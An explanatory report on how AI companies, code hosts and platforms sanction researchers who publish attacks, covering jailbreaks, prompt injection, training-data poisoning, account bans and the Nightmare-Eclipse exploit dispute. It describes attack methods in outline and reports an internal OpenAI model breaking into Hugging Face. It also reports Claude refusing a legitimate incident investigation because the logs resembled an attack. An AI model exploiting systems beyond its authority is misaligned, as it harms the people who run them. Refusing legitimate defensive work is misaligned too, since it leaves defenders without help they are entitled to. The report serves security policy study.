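# Sanctions and Bans Against AI Security Researchers Who Publish Attacks

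## What does it mean to publish an attack on an AI system, and who can punish it?

AI security research is the study of how people can make artificial intelligence systems misbehave and how developers can prevent it. Researchers attack chatbots, image generators and AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions, such as sending email), and many of them publish what they find in papers, blog posts or code. The practice comes from ordinary computer security, where "attack papers" were once more controversial but are now routine. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) give the reasoning for it in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*: a weakness exists whether or not anyone describes it, publication pushes the owner to repair it, and other designers learn what to avoid. Security researchers still expect an author to offer some insight or remedy beyond the attack itself.

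AI companies have closed researchers' accounts, and code hosts, online communities and conferences have removed work or excluded its authors. Here, a sanction means any such penalty, from a deleted post to a lawsuit. Whether a sanction is reasonable depends a good deal on what the researcher did, and "publishing an attack" can mean several different things.

### The main kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Suppose a museum sets up a chatbot to discuss only its paintings, and a visitor gets football scores from it by asking it to play a sports commentator. The same trick matters more when the refused subject is weapons. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried eleven known techniques on eight models that anyone can download, and the share of unsafe answers rose from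 11.08% to 18.65%. The share rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the larger ones.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in a web page, document or email that an AI system reads, and the system follows them instead of its user or operator. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example in which a landlord hides a message in an apartment listing, and an assistant searching for apartments recommends that listing whatever its user wanted. The victim of such an attack is usually the user, who typed nothing unusual. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, calls this "indirect" prompt injection and also uses "prompt injection" for some instructions that users type themselves.

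Poisoning happens earlier, while a model is being trained. An attacker plants doctored text where a developer will collect training data, and the finished model has a hidden behavior. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models to produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The attack worked with 250 doctored documents but not with 100. About the same number was needed for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model was trained on far more clean text. Someone can also offer an already poisoned model for others to build on. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which the hidden behavior survived further training by the new owner.

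Attackers can extract private data from models because models memorize parts of their training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) sent thousands of nearly empty prompts to GPT-J-6B, an older open model, and collected the email addresses in its replies. On average, a run produced 374 distinct addresses that appear in the email archive of the energy company Enron, which is part of the model's training data. Checking against the training data is necessary because models readily invent realistic addresses.

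### One finding, three routes

In a hypothetical case, a graduate student discovers that a sentence hidden in a hotel review makes a travel assistant email its user's itinerary to whoever wrote the review. One company sells the assistant, another supplies the model inside it, and rival assistants probably have the same weakness. The student has a working example and has to decide whom to tell.

The quietest choice is to report the flaw privately. On March 1 the student writes to the company that sells the assistant, and its security staff learn of the flaw that week. The model supplier learns of it only if the company passes the message on. Travelers, rival companies and other researchers learn nothing unless someone later tells them. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel regard this as a serious gap, because a flaw in one general-purpose system often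 appears in others and researchers who report at all may tell only one developer.

Many private reports go through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The company lists the products open to testing, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and the conduct it forbids. A researcher sends a report detailed enough for staff to reproduce the flaw, and the company grades its severity, which largely determines the payment. Outside platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd often handle the submissions. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 40% ran a program with rewards, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 36% had no public reporting channel.

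The student's finding would qualify under many of these programs because it leaks a user's data, but an ordinary jailbreak often would not. Piao and colleagues found that only three of the eleven vendors whose policies mentioned jailbreaking treated it as eligible. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing it completely may be infeasible. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that merely produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine, but it will consider flaws that could lead directly to harm. Some vendors that refuse to pay for AI flaws still accept reports by email or an online form.

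Private programs tend to offer the large rewards for jailbreaks. OpenAI now offers $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak that defeats its set of biosafety tests, double the earlier sum. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires every participant to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A company may quickly fix a flaw reported this way, but the public cannot check whether it has.

Coordinated disclosure starts with the same private message on March 1, and the student publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline, say May 30. In the meantime, the two sides decide who else to tell. The model supplier might learn in the second week, rival companies in April, and everyone else at the end of May, ideally after the repair. *CVD in a Nutshell* describes this as a process in which participants keep asking what they should do and who else needs to know, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".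 The guide comes from CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and vendors.

Coordinated disclosure is similar to an older practice called "responsible disclosure". According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, under responsible disclosure the finder announces a timeline and expects the vendor to adapt, while under coordinated disclosure they negotiate one. CERT/CC also dislikes the word "responsible" because it implies a judgment. It says vendors consider it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while finders consider it irresponsible for vendors to take so long to fix the problem.

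This arrangement assumes that a repair is coming, which may not hold for AI. OpenAI told researchers in its bounty policy, quoted by Piao and colleagues, that model safety problems are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. If that is right, a deadline for some findings leaves time to add a filter or warn other companies, but the underlying weakness remains at publication. Longpre and Appel want a central office to send each report to the affected developers, data providers and hosting services, and to set the delay before the report is made public.

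Under full disclosure, the student posts the technical details and a proof of concept on March 1, with no waiting period. A proof of concept is working code or a worked example showing that the attack succeeds. The company learns of the attack from the same post as its customers, its rivals and any thieves who read it. The post puts pressure on the company to act, which *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) identifies as the traditional purpose of full disclosure. Travelers can protect themselves immediately by cutting off the assistant's access to their email, but thieves can also start using the attack immediately. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give thieves the advantage until a remedy is available.

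### Finding, demonstrating, describing, releasing

Debates about these cases often treat four separate acts as one. The first is finding the flaw. Our student could do that with a personal account, a made-up itinerary and a private test page, so that no stranger's data is at risk. Even so, the testing sends hostile inputs to a company's servers, and the company may notice. OpenAI says its monitors can catch prompt injection research and testing on its platform before anyone uses the attack in earnest. Vassilev and colleagues list banning users among the possible responses to an attack, "if their intentions appear malicious". Intentions are hard to infer from a log, because a careful tester can look much like a thief preparing an attack. A researcher can therefore lose an account before publishing anything.

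A live demonstration is an attack on a system or community in real use rather than on a test copy. In this case, the student would plant the sentence among a real hotel's reviews and wait for real travelers. That would be better evidence that the attack works outside the laboratory, but it would put people at risk who never agreed to take part.

The student could describe the flaw in general terms, saying only that travel assistants sometimes obey instructions in reviews, or could publish the exact sentence. Maple and colleagues propose deciding how much to publish by asking whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially cuts the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They applied this test to their own benchmark and published a grade for each model, results for each broad category of attack, the scoring rules and the error rates of their automated judge.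 They withheld the attack prompts, templates and code, which approved auditors and researchers can see under controlled conditions. Because publication can't be undone, they weighed each item by its worst realistic harm rather than the harm they expected.

Preventing misuse was only one of their reasons for withholding the test prompts. Developers can train a model on published prompts and raise its score without making it more robust. But withholding the prompts prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment. JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, instead requires contributors to release their attack materials openly.

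Releasing a usable tool goes further than describing an attack, because people can use the tool without understanding the attack. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking, of which 27 released their code or prompts and 27 withheld them. Of the papers that released them, 70% acknowledged that the work could help attackers as well as defenders, compared with 44% of those that withheld them, so ignorance of the danger does not explain the releases. The line between describing an attack and releasing a tool is blurry. A short proof of concept that runs once against the student's own test page is code, but it is very different from a program that plants hidden sentences on a thousand sites.

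### Who can impose a sanction

Five kinds of body can punish a researcher for one or more of these acts, and their powers differ in source and scope.

| Who acts | Source of authority | Typical sanctions | Effect on the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Terms of service, which users accept when they open an account | Warning, restricted use, temporary or permanent account ban | Loses access to that company's hosted models; published work stays up |
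| Code hosts and social platforms | Content rules, usually part of the user agreement | Removal of code or posts, account suspension | Loses an audience and a place to publish; copies elsewhere survive |
| Communities and conferences | Codes of conduct and submission rules | Rejection or withdrawal of a paper, exclusion of a member | Loses standing and contact with peers |
| Bug bounty operators | Program rules | Refusal of payment, removal from the program | Loses income and an official reporting channel |
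| Governments and courts | Statutes, regulations and court orders | Prosecution, damages, injunctions, export restrictions | Risks money or liberty, with or without having accepted any terms |

Most AI researchers first encounter the company's power to punish, and broad wording makes its use hard to predict. Longpre and Appel point to terms that forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, cover much normal testing. The company is also an interested party, since the account it closes may belong to someone who has just embarrassed it. But an account ban only hinders research that requires an account. All eight models that Maple and colleagues tested are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. The benchmark's rules allowed developers to decline publication only where a license or terms of use prohibited benchmarking,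 and none declined.

Conferences exert control mainly by deciding which papers to accept. The four leading academic security conferences all link to ethical guidelines in their calls for papers, according to *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025). CCS links to the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, while IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security link to the Menlo Report, a set of principles for computing research. Of 1,154 papers from the 2024 conferences, 839 did not discuss ethics. Readers of those papers often can't tell how the authors weighed the risks, though the omission doesn't make the research unethical.

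Bounty operators have more limited power over researchers. A researcher who breaks a program's rules mostly loses what the program offered, which can include a promise not to sue people who test in good faith. If the researcher signed a non-disclosure agreement, publishing could also breach that contract.

Governments can punish even people who never signed an agreement, using laws against unauthorized computer access and export controls on some of the tools. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* recounts that a 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen states, added intrusion software to a list of restricted goods, and that a 2021 EU regulation did the same. These controls affect someone who sends a working tool abroad more than someone who explains a flaw in general terms.

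A researcher can also face several sanctions at once. If the student violated the travel assistant's terms by testing it, planted the sentence in a real hotel's reviews and then posted the code, the assistant's maker could close the account, the code host could delete the files, a conference could reject the paper and a traveler whose itinerary leaked could sue. Each could act without waiting for the others or agreeing with them about which act was the offense.

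## When do AI companies ban the accounts of people who test their models?

In the best-documented account bans, a researcher's prompts or a developer's files looked like abuse to the company. OpenAI later admitted that one of its bans was a mistake. Researchers who attack the models themselves are in a weaker position, because the leading companies forbid most of this work unless they have approved it.

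### What the terms forbid

Companies have separate rules for testers who attack an AI model itself, for example by jailbreaking it, and testers who use the model to examine something else, such as the software in a television. The table draws on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, and *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Google's entry on reverse engineering comes from an archived policy for Google Cloud customers.

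| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | No "circumventing our safeguards" and no "unsolicited safety testing" | No "jailbreaking or prompt injection" without Anthropic's prior authorization | No "manipulating the model to contravene our policies" |
| Reverse engineering | Forbidden for OpenAI's own models and systems | Security research allowed on systems the user owns or operates | Forbidden for Cloud services if the aim is to find vulnerabilities, unless the contract permits it |
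| Cyber misuse | No breach of another's system, no "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | No search for flaws without the system owner's authorization, no malware | No content that facilitates malware, phishing or disruption of services |
| Exceptions for research | Case by case, for specific partners | Prior authorization, or an authorized bug bounty or disclosure program | Possible on educational or scientific grounds, among others |

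OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, the phrase covers any search for dangerous behavior that OpenAI did not ask for. But the same policy permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" in a passage about training other models. A researcher who counts how often ChatGPT refuses dangerous requests is arguably doing both unsolicited safety testing and model evaluation. The ban on reverse engineering covers only OpenAI's own products, so a customer may still use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reverse-engineer other software.

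Anthropic allows users to look for flaws only in systems they own or whose owner has consented. Claude belongs to Anthropic, so jailbreaking it requires Anthropic's consent. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) introduced the detailed list of forbidden hacking activities in September of that year.

Google has the broadest written exception, but the company says only that it "may" apply the exception, and the policy gives researchers no way to ask in advance whether it will. Google's general terms are stricter and forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs", according to the copy on ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such documents.

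Smaller developers have sometimes offered less. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers and found that Midjourney, an image generator company, had no bug bounty, no access program for researchers and no promise to protect them. Its terms at the time prohibited bypassing safety guardrails. The terms also included a warning to anyone who knowingly infringed intellectual property and cost Midjourney money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues regarded this as a threat against research into copied images, although the wording refers to infringement.

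### From flag to appeal

Enforcement usually starts with an automated flag. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes using classifiers, programs that sort activity by apparent risk, to look for signs of suspicious cyber activity. OpenAI warned that the classifiers might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it adjusted the programs.

A flag may block a single answer without any action against the account. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An ordinary user sees the notice "This chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", with advice to rephrase the request or apply for verified access, while a verified user gets working code. Anthropic's filters also block individual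 answers, and the company says that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

A person may then review the flagged activity. Google uses both automated systems and human review, according to the enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, but does not promise that a human will examine every case.

AI companies differ in how much evidence they require before they act against an account. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or terminate a user it only suspects of a violation. Google says it restricts users after repeated, confirmed violations, but the restrictions can cover the whole Google account, including email and files. OpenAI may suspend a user who has broken a rule or whose activity "could cause risk or harm" to anyone, so a careful researcher could lose access to ChatGPT without breaking a specific rule.

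Companies normally notify users by email or inside the product. For lesser problems, OpenAI sends a warning that may identify the policy at issue and set a deadline for changing the behavior. Users can appeal through the link in the email or an online form. OpenAI asks for the account's identification numbers and any relevant context, so a researcher can explain the work. At Anthropic, the appeal form appears when the banned user logs in. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, banned users can export their data, although the type of violation may limit how much they get.

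In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic and Google now have one too. It is harder to tell how well these processes work. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer complained that their appeal had been rejected automatically and that they had lost years of work. OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again but could not estimate how long that would take. Only the customer has described what led to the ban.

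The company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal. A user outside Europe who still objects must generally take OpenAI to private arbitration unless they opted out within 30 days of opening the account. OpenAI's terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months.

### Cyber filters and verified access in 2026

AI companies tightened their cyber filters in 2026 as their models became better at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* separated requests with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, from dual-use work that helps both attackers and defenders, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Security professionals could apply to have the filters relaxed for dual-use work but not for ransomware.

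Many defenders still ran into high refusal rates across the leading models, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said that a tester can hardly confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, according to Antipov's Russian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026). Others in the industry told TechCrunch that the same request could be answered in full one day and refused the next, even after the company had verified them.

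Filters can also hinder the investigation of an attack. An internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude, which refused many requests because the attack logs resembled an attack. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open model running on their own machines, and reconstructed about 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report.

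OpenAI responded by verifying users through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February. By April, it was planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward checking who is using them. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters from OpenAI's general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less often.

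The access level makes a large difference for offensive testing. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue makes little difference here because the general model refuses these requests even after OpenAI removes the filters around it. The test covers unusually risky requests, so Blue may help much more with code review or malware analysis.

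Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Anthropic and the US government together review each new organization for the Specialized tier. Individuals can join only the Defense tier, and only on a paid plan, so an independent bug hunter cannot get the access that a company's testing team can. OpenAI accepts approved individuals at both of its levels but requires them to use hardware security keys.

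Some applicants will not qualify at any level. Anthropic may turn away organizations whose main business is not defensive security, whose identity it cannot confirm, or whose legal environment might force them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Each criterion has an obvious security rationale, but together they favor established companies in friendly countries. Researchers who work under a pseudonym must at least tell the company who they are.

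Others qualify but have reasons not to participate. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, told TechCrunch that his company preferred to find and exploit flaws with models running on its own machines, so that the material never left its control. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and a leak could expose users before a fix exists.

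The bigger limitation for people who publish attacks on AI models is that these programs were not designed for them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies still apply after approval. A company with Red Team access could ask Claude to help exploit a flaw in its own server, but would need separate authorization to jailbreak Claude.

### The reported bans

Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect researchers' anonymity, and their paper includes no response from the companies, so outsiders cannot judge whether most of these suspensions were fair. Longpre and colleagues were also advocates, proposing that companies promise not to sue or ban good-faith researchers, but they acknowledged that OpenAI's enforcement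 was often lax.

The paper gives the most detail about Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote it. Southen and Gary Marcus had published evidence that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". According to the paper, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Without refunds, such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open another account. Of the cases here, this one most resembles retaliation for a finding. But Southen had to make Midjourney reproduce protected material to get the images, and an automated system might have flagged that regardless of his purpose.

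Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, lost his Google accounts without attacking any model, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. He had uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive, unaware that it contained images of child sexual abuse. Google told him that his account had content that "involves a child being sexually abused or exploited" and that this might be illegal. Google was right about the images but could not tell from them why Russo had them. He reported the dataset to a child safety organization, which led to its removal from the academic site that distributed it. He remained locked out for months, which he called "devastating".

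Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, has said that OpenAI banned and later reinstated the account Pliny used in 2025.

The evidence is much better for the case of a security researcher who posts as @log4j. In October 2026, @log4j used Codex to reverse-engineer the software of a 2025 Samsung television and published the work. Two days later, on October 23, OpenAI deactivated the account for "cyber abuse", and the researcher lost about $500 in credit. The researcher denied using OpenAI's tools to look for malicious vulnerabilities or write exploits, and said the work involved only local analysis of their own device.

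Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, soon wrote that "these blocks are mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and that Codex users were free to reverse-engineer. On November 3, eleven days after the ban, OpenAI restored the account and apologized by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. 凤凰网 reported that the email did not mention reverse engineering or announce a policy change. The use of Codex alone could have triggered the filter, which would fit Gogineni's explanation, though the timing raises the suspicion that OpenAI was punishing the publication.

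In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, Koebler (2026) found other users whom OpenAI had warned or restricted after they asked Codex to analyze hardware or even their own code. Claude users mostly reported refusals and kept their accounts. Koebler concluded that large AI companies were protecting large hardware manufacturers from their own customers. OpenAI's apology counts against that explanation in its case. However, the apology came only after a public argument, and a less prominent user might have waited longer.

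### Why a good filter still bans researchers

A company can wrongly ban many security researchers even with a filter that seems accurate. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious and 500 belong to security researchers. The filter catches most of the malicious accounts and almost never bans an ordinary user, but it bans 60% of the researchers because their work looks like an attack.

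| Group | Accounts | Share the filter bans | Accounts banned | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 53% |
| Researchers | 500 | 60% | 300 | 18% |
| Everyone else | 998,500 | 0.05% | 499 | 29% |

Nearly half of the 1,699 banned accounts belong to people who did nothing malicious. Researchers hold one account in 2,000 but receive almost one ban in five, and a researcher is 1,200 times as likely as an ordinary user to be banned. The error rate for ordinary users is only 0.05%, but it applies to almost a million people. If it doubled to 0.1%, only 41% of the banned accounts would be malicious.

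Appeals can reverse many of the mistaken bans. If reviewers looked at every ban and reinstated 80% of the researchers and ordinary users, but also mistakenly reinstated 10% of the malicious users, the company would restore 240 researchers, about 399 ordinary users and 90 malicious users. Malicious accounts would then make up about 84% of the remaining bans. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how much harm those 90 malicious users could do.

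### The companies' case

The companies' main defense is that they can see a request but not the intention behind it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might be a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a thief who copied the code from someone else. Asking users to explain themselves does not solve the problem, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher and imitate a researcher's prompts. Even Longpre and colleagues, who want more protection for researchers, accept that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty, though they think companies can overcome it.

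AI companies have good reason to check the identities of people who say they are researchers. OpenAI combines identity checks with monitoring and signed declarations about the work, which makes a false claim riskier for the person who makes it. The potential harm from misuse is also growing. In the core of one popular operating system, GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control of a machine. A company that offered such a model to anyone who claimed to be a researcher would probably help some criminals.

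Doubt about intent is a better argument for blocking a request than for closing an account. A block withholds the dangerous answer from everyone who asks and does fairly little harm to an honest researcher. A ban also takes away the researcher's credit, saved work and access for unrelated projects. Companies can fairly reply that an attacker who meets only blocks will keep rephrasing until something works, and that bans discourage this. That argument is convincing for an account that has tried to evade the filters a hundred times, but much weaker for a paying customer who openly took apart a television. An attacker whom OpenAI bans can also still download an open model.

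## When do code hosts and social platforms remove attack research or ban its authors?

Code hosts and social platforms often remove attack research under broad rules, such as bans on malware or on disrupting the site. They do not always explain how the rule applies. Researchers can keep testing after a removal, unlike after a ban by an AI company.

### Jailbreak forums and doctored models

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum where more than 229,000 members shared ways to bypass the safety filters of AI models. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, the notice cited only a violation of Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Jailbreaking ChatGPT does not obviously interfere with Reddit, and some people speculated that Reddit was protecting its data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI. Many members regrouped on Discord,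 a chat service, and some moved their prompts to decentralized platforms. The ban dispersed the members more than it suppressed the material, because a jailbreak is often only a few paragraphs of text and is easy to repost.

X went further in its terms of January 15, 2026, which forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls. X can close the account of anyone who breaks the rule. The clause seems to be aimed at attacks on X's own services, which include the chatbot Grok. If so, researchers should be safe posting a jailbreak of another company's model, but posting a successful attack on Grok would give X evidence of a violation. PiunikaWeb saw signs of coordination among the major platforms, but two companies acting within weeks of each other is weak evidence of that.

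Hugging Face has removed models whose makers wanted to demonstrate a danger. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, released GPT-4chan, an open model he had further trained on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racism. He had also let the model post there. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads. Its notice classed using the model to spread hate speech, spam or harassment as misuse. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment on 4chan inappropriate. Copies of the model continued to circulate on other sites.

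In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated PoisonGPT, an open model it had edited to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but answer most other questions normally. Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that had made the original. Hugging Face disabled the model for breaching its terms of service. Mithril's article explaining the experiment stayed online, along with its advertisement for a product that would let developers verify where a model came from.

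### Nightmare-Eclipse against Microsoft

A dispute over ordinary Windows software shows in much more detail how a platform ban works. From April 2026, a researcher calling himself Nightmare-Eclipse published exploits for zero-days, flaws that had no fix at the time. Several gave an ordinary user full control of a Windows computer. Others disabled Defender, the built-in antivirus program, or bypassed BitLocker, the encryption that protects the files on a stolen laptop. He posted the code on GitHub, Microsoft's code host.

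The timeline relies mainly on Notebookcheck's *Nightmare Eclipse banned from GitHub and GitLab, vows July 14 attack* (2026), Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026), CSO Online's *Microsoft feud escalates as researcher drops new Windows zero-day* (2026) and Burnel (2026), in *Windows Zero-Days*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
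| April 2 | Nightmare-Eclipse publishes BlueHammer, his first exploit |
| April 10 | Earliest real attack with his tools that the security firm Huntress confirmed |
| April 14 | Microsoft fixes the BlueHammer flaw |
| May 13 | He publishes MiniPlasma, the sixth exploit, a day after Microsoft's monthly fixes |
| May 21 | Microsoft fixes the flaws behind two more exploits, RedSun and UnDefend |
| About May 23 | GitHub removes his account |
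| May 26 or 27 | GitLab, a rival code host, suspends his replacement account |
| May 27 | Microsoft condemns the releases and mentions its Digital Crimes Unit |
| A few days later | Microsoft says it does not intend to act against people who publish research |
| June 9 | He returns to GitHub with a seventh exploit |
| July 14 | He publishes LegacyHive, in a deliberately weakened form |
| September 12–13 | He names himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former Microsoft employee |

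The date of GitHub's ban is uncertain. ThreatCluster (2026), a site that compiles security news, puts it on May 25. By either date, Microsoft had fixed the three flaws that attackers were known to be using.

Accounts also conflict on whether the researcher reported the flaws before he published them. Microsoft's security response center, which handles such reports, wrote in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that he had not shared the details before release. In *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, Simpson (2026) relays the researcher's claim that he had reported the flaws and included the exploit code. According to The Hacker News (2026), he accused Microsoft of refusing to communicate and of deleting the account he used to report bugs.

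The security blogger Jericho sided with the researcher, concluding in *MSRC; Tell The Whole Story Please* (2026) that he had apparently tried to coordinate, had a bad experience and then released the code. But Jericho was working from the two sides' blogs. Both versions could be true if the researcher had reported earlier bugs but not these six. In his complaint about the deleted account, as The Hacker News quotes it, he does not say which bugs he had reported.

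In September, Naceri gave a different explanation. According to Burnel's summary, he says Microsoft dismissed him from its security response center in Germany in September 2024 because it suspected him of sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders, but never told him which vulnerability or which outsiders. He turned down a settlement of €55,000 plus a year's salary, sued and lost almost completely. "They fired me for no reason, it was never about the bounties", he wrote. Microsoft had not responded publicly when Burnel's article appeared.

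If the account is accurate, the releases were at least partly a protest about a job, and the dispute over reporting channels explains less than it seemed to in May. A grudge against Microsoft does not explain all of his targets, because in early September he also released exploits for products from CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*).

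### Threats from both sides

The researcher's own words make him hard to defend. After losing the GitHub account, he promised a release on July 14 that "will make sure your bones are shattered that day". He had already warned that he would move on to remotely exploitable flaws if Microsoft kept dismissing his reports. He knew that other people would be harmed, because he told Microsoft that "you're making everyone else pay for it", according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Dispute with Security Researcher Escalates as Sides Trade Threats*. He released most of his exploits within hours of Microsoft's monthly updates, when customers faced the longest wait for the next scheduled fix. The security company Barracuda Networks called him a malicious actor with a personal grievance.

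Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, disagreed. In CyberScoop's *Nightmare Eclipse incident shows the researcher-vendor fights may never fully go away*, she argued that announcing a publication date is lawful because publication is lawful, however ugly the tone. She draws the line at using a flaw to extort or attack people. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise, found the researcher "extremely petty" but thought Microsoft had made matters worse.

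On July 14, the researcher published LegacyHive without some of the parts an attacker would need, to prevent immediate misuse, according to SecurityWeek's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops 'LegacyHive' Windows Zero-Day* (2026). He said a capable reader could restore them. The release was much milder than what he had threatened, but Microsoft could not have known in May that it would be.

Microsoft's threat was also ambiguous. In a post on May 27, the company described criminals who search for flaws to attack its customers, then promised that its Digital Crimes Unit would "continue bringing cases against these actors and those that enable their criminal activity". Read strictly, "these actors" are the criminals, but "those that enable" them could easily include someone who publishes an exploit, and many researchers understood it that way. Moussouris called the mention of the unit "over the top", according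 to The Next Web's *Microsoft threatened a security researcher with criminal prosecution*. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, pointed out that the company had hired a researcher known as SandboxEscaper in 2019 after she published Windows exploits in much the same way.

Within days, Microsoft wrote that it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research". It said it would still work with the police when someone broke the law and caused real harm to customers, and it admitted that some of its dealings with researchers had "fallen short". The Stack described the statement as an attempt to calm the dispute. By then, the threat had already brought the researcher some support. He wrote on May 29 that several people had contacted him and that some "just literally gave me free vulnerabilities".

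### GitHub's policy on exploits

GitHub wrote its current rules after a dispute over exploit code for a Microsoft product. In March 2021, a researcher posted a proof of concept for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in the email server Microsoft Exchange. Chinese state-sponsored groups were already using the flaws to break into servers around the world (The Hacker News, 2021). GitHub removed the code, saying its rules did not allow exploits for flaws under active attack. Many critics alleged that GitHub was acting for its owner, Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*.

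GitHub responded by asking the public to comment on new rules. Mike Hanley, its chief security officer, promised in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) that GitHub would strive to be "an open and impartial platform for security research". In June, GitHub adopted a revised policy, explained in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), that explicitly permits dual-use research. GitHub says it will assume people post such material with good intentions.

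GitHub's current policy allows it to restrict dual-use material only in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", to disrupt an attack that uses GitHub to deliver the exploit or malware. For example, if an intruder's program downloads an exploit from GitHub onto every computer it enters, removing the file interrupts the attack. If the program uses a saved copy instead, removing the file doesn't stop the attack, and the policy gives no reason to remove it.

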